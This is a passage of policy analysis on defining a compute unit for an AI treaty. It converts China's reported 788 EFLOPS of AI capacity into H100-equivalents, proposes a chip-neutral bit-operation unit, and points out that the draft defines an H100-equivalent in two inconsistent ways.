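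Chinese officials already measure computing capacity in a similar way, so a Chinese negotiator would recognise the quantity at once. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS (788 million trillion operations per second) in mid-2025. If that is a dense 16-bit rate, it equals the capacity of about 796,000 H100s. Chinese statistics have used both 32-bit and 16-bit rates, so they too need a rule about number formats.

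The link to the H100 is also easy to remove, because the chip only supplies a convenient number. A treaty could define its unit as one trillion bit-operations per second, where an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit-operations. Every chip would keep its present TPP, and the text need not mention NVIDIA or the American regulations. The cap of 253,440 might be rounded to 250,000, but that would put the WSE-3 over the cap, since its estimated rating is about 253,000.

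A restatement could also correct the draft's definition of an H100-equivalent, which is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second "or" a TPP of 15,840. The two measures agree for the H100 but differ for newer chips. A Rubin is 4.04 H100-equivalents by the first and 8.84 by the second. The draft's rule for clusters uses TPP, but a government declaring single chips could choose whichever figure suited it.

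New wording would probably resolve the symbolic objection, and the veto in the MIRI draft would give China more influence over the unit than it ever had over CTP or APP. That would leave two harder objections, the advantage TPP gives the newest American chips and American distrust of Huawei's figures.
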